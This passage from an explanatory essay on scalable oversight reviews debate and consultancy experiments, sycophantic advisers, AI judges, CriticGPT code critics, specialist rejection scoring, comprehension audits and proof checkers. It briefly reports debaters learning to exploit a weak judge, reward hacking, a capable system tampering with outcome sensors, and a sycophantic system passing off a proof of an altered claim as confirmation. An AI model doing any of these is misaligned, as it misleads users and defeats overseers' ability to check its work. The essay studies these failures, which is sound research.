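Among the 92 people who answered a question and then judged a debate on it, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who used a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but it started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with only 92 people, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

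Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied a subject on which people had stronger opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, with access to scientific sources. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Sceptics also improved with consultancy, so debate's advantage for them was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

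These averages combine people who began with the wrong answer and people who began with the right one. The next table, calculated from the two papers' results, shows the two groups separately.

| | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Technology claims, debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Technology claims, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
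| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

In both studies, debate corrected no more of the people who started out wrong than consultancy did. Its advantage was that far fewer people abandoned a right answer. Carro and colleagues are right that debate corrected many more beliefs than it made wrong, but a single adviser who was wrong half the time corrected just as large a share of the mistaken beliefs.

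Carro and colleagues also asked about each topic in general, such as whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Of the 45 people in the debate group who held the false general belief, nine chose the right specific statement before the debate and 20 did afterwards. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and more than half of the 45 were still wrong. Strong opinions were also hard to shift in the COVID-19 study, where debate corrected a third of the people who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer.

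#### When the consultant shared the judge's mistake

In consultancy, the results differed greatly between consultants who agreed with the judge and those who didn't, which the average doesn't show. Whether they agreed was a matter of chance, but the COVID-19 study reports the two groups' results separately.

| Consultant's position | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
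| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

The last two rows are catch rates. Judges caught 49.3% of the consultant's errors when those errors contradicted their own view, and 18.9% when the errors agreed with it. Some of the 18.9% probably came from judges wavering, since about 10% of judges also abandoned a right answer that the consultant supported. The claims that judges misjudged at first may also have been harder. Even so, this is strong evidence that errors are much harder to catch when they match what the overseer already thinks.

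Judges with mainstream views caught 4 of 43 such errors, while sceptics caught 13 of 47. The sceptics also rejected more of the errors that contradicted their views, so they may simply have trusted the consultant less. Mainstream views about COVID-19 are not domain expertise, and the two groups were about equally accurate at the start.

With a sycophantic adviser, every mistaken user would fall in the last row. By these figures, about 19% of them would end up with the right answer, compared with 45% after a debate and 75% after advice from an honest consultant who knew the user was wrong. An ordinary chatbot falls between the sycophantic and honest advisers. If it corrected mistaken users at least half the time, it would probably lead more of them to the right answer than a debate would. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how sycophantic the single adviser is.

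### Several judges, and AI judges

Combining the opinions of several non-experts may help further. After 216 people had judged debates, Carro and colleagues sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The groups' majority votes were 43.1% accurate before the debate and 62.5% accurate after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised the final figure to 65.3%, a difference of only two groups. Discussing the debate in a chat room instead did not improve people's accuracy.

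As with graders, voting doesn't correct a misconception that most of the group share, and weighting votes by confidence may make the result worse if the people who hold it are especially sure of it.

Using AI judges would be cheaper, but the results are mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave the judges no particular beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also instructed some judges to hold false beliefs. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A judge that keeps its false belief in this setup may only be following instructions.

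Most of these experiments used models that were not trained to debate. Carro and colleagues cite newer work in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They also cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

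### Critics that point to the bug

An AI critic also searches for errors on the overseer's behalf, but no opponent defends the other side. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to write critiques of code. People inserted bugs into programs, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than a human reviewer did. Ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more than the human reviewer when prompted to review the code.

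The human reviewers were contractors with a fair amount of Python experience, not the best programmers available. The researchers gave three reasons for the reviewers' lower catch rate, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked the domain knowledge a task required, and the tasks were difficult. If that ranking is right, the critics helped more by looking at more of the code than by knowing more about it.

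With a good critique, an overseer can check a suspected error instead of having to find it. Most of the engineers who built the profile endpoint didn't notice that one user could edit another's profile. If a critic had told them, they could have tested this by logging in as two different users. The physicists who looked at GPT-6 Astra's objections to their solutions had a similar advantage, since they knew which step to examine.

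It is harder to tell a real fault from an invented one when no test can settle the question, for example when an AI critic claims that an encryption method is weak. Overseers can reduce the risk of sycophancy by showing the critic only the code, not their own opinion of it.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions cover so many fields that no single expert can answer them, but several experts together can rule out many wrong answers. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what is wrong. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements.

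Suppose each question has K possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in their field. If the specialist says no, that answer is ruled out. Let q be the share of these questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out answer. Then:

Estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out answer 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. A wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the one the specialist happened to rule out, so if 10% of the model's answers are ruled-out options, about 30% must be wrong.

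Estimating accuracy from rejections takes far more judgements than using a normal answer key. If a model is right 70% of the time on questions with four options, about 390 rejections are as informative as 100 known right answers. If it is right 20% of the time with 16 options, it takes about 7,100. In a test on medical abstracts, rejections alone gave an estimate of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of financial reports from 16 industries, rejections gave 10.8% and ordinary labels gave 19.4%. The researchers generated the rejections in both tests from existing answer keys rather than from specialists, who would sometimes rule out the right answer by mistake.

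This method estimates how often a model is wrong, but it isn't designed to catch particular errors. In the four-option example, the rejections expose only a third of the wrong answers. To check a single diagnosis, a hospital would do better to ask the specialist whose field covers it. One advantage of choosing specialists at random is that the same rejections can be used to score any number of models.

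### When nobody has the reference answer

Researchers tested each of these methods against known answers. If a model becomes better than every expert at a task, researchers can no longer score the overseers, and even a specialist's rejections may be unreliable. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method would need a new measure of accuracy if people could no longer give useful feedback.

Cotra suggests relying on a track record. If a method has helped people at several levels of ability match more capable people in several subjects, there is no particular reason to expect it to fail once the model is slightly better than the best human. This argument is reasonable when the model is only slightly better, but no method here has such a record yet. Debate worked well on hidden stories but much less well on mathematics and logic, and it usually failed to correct people who held a mistaken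 belief.

People can check some answers by waiting for the outcome. Later scans may show whether a diagnosis was right, and a share price can show whether a forecast was accurate. Cotra warns that this may stop working too, because a sufficiently capable system could tamper with the cameras and sensors used to measure the outcome.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that AI could produce too much work for humans to oversee before the work becomes too difficult for them. They know of no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production. They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of AI research and ask its human overseers to explain it without AI help. Work on it would stop if they couldn't. The auditors wouldn't need a reference answer for the research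 itself, but they would have to know enough to recognise a bad explanation.

### What a proof checker replaces

In mathematics, a computer can do part of the overseer's job. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The proof has to be in a formal language, which an AI system can write. How confident or persuasive the AI system was, and what the user hoped to hear, don't affect the result, so an overseer who can't follow any of the proof can still rely on the result.

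Requiring a formal proof that passes a proof checker removes the most direct kind of sycophantic error. Suppose a student believes that every sequence of numbers that stays between two limits settles towards a single value. That is false, since a sequence can alternate between 0 and 1 forever. A chatbot could agree with the student and write a convincing argument, but it could not produce a formal proof of the claim that passes the checker.

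A sycophantic system could, however, prove a slightly different statement. The student's claim is true if the sequence also never decreases, so the system could add that condition and present the valid proof as confirmation that the student was right. The checker would accept the proof because it is correct for the modified statement. Someone has to read the formal statement and notice that it differs from the student's claim. That takes some knowledge, though far less than checking a long proof, and a student who doesn't see why the extra condition matters might accept the proof.

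Software has the same division of labour. A developer can write a security rule in a formal language, and an AI system can try to prove that the code obeys it. If the proof succeeds, nobody has to search the code for violations of that rule. But someone still has to think of the rule and state it correctly, as with automatic tests.

Most of the advice in the earlier experiments can't be checked this way. No formal statement captures whether a shadow on a mammogram is a tumour or whether a tutor's praise was effective, so an overseer still has to judge the evidence or find someone who can.
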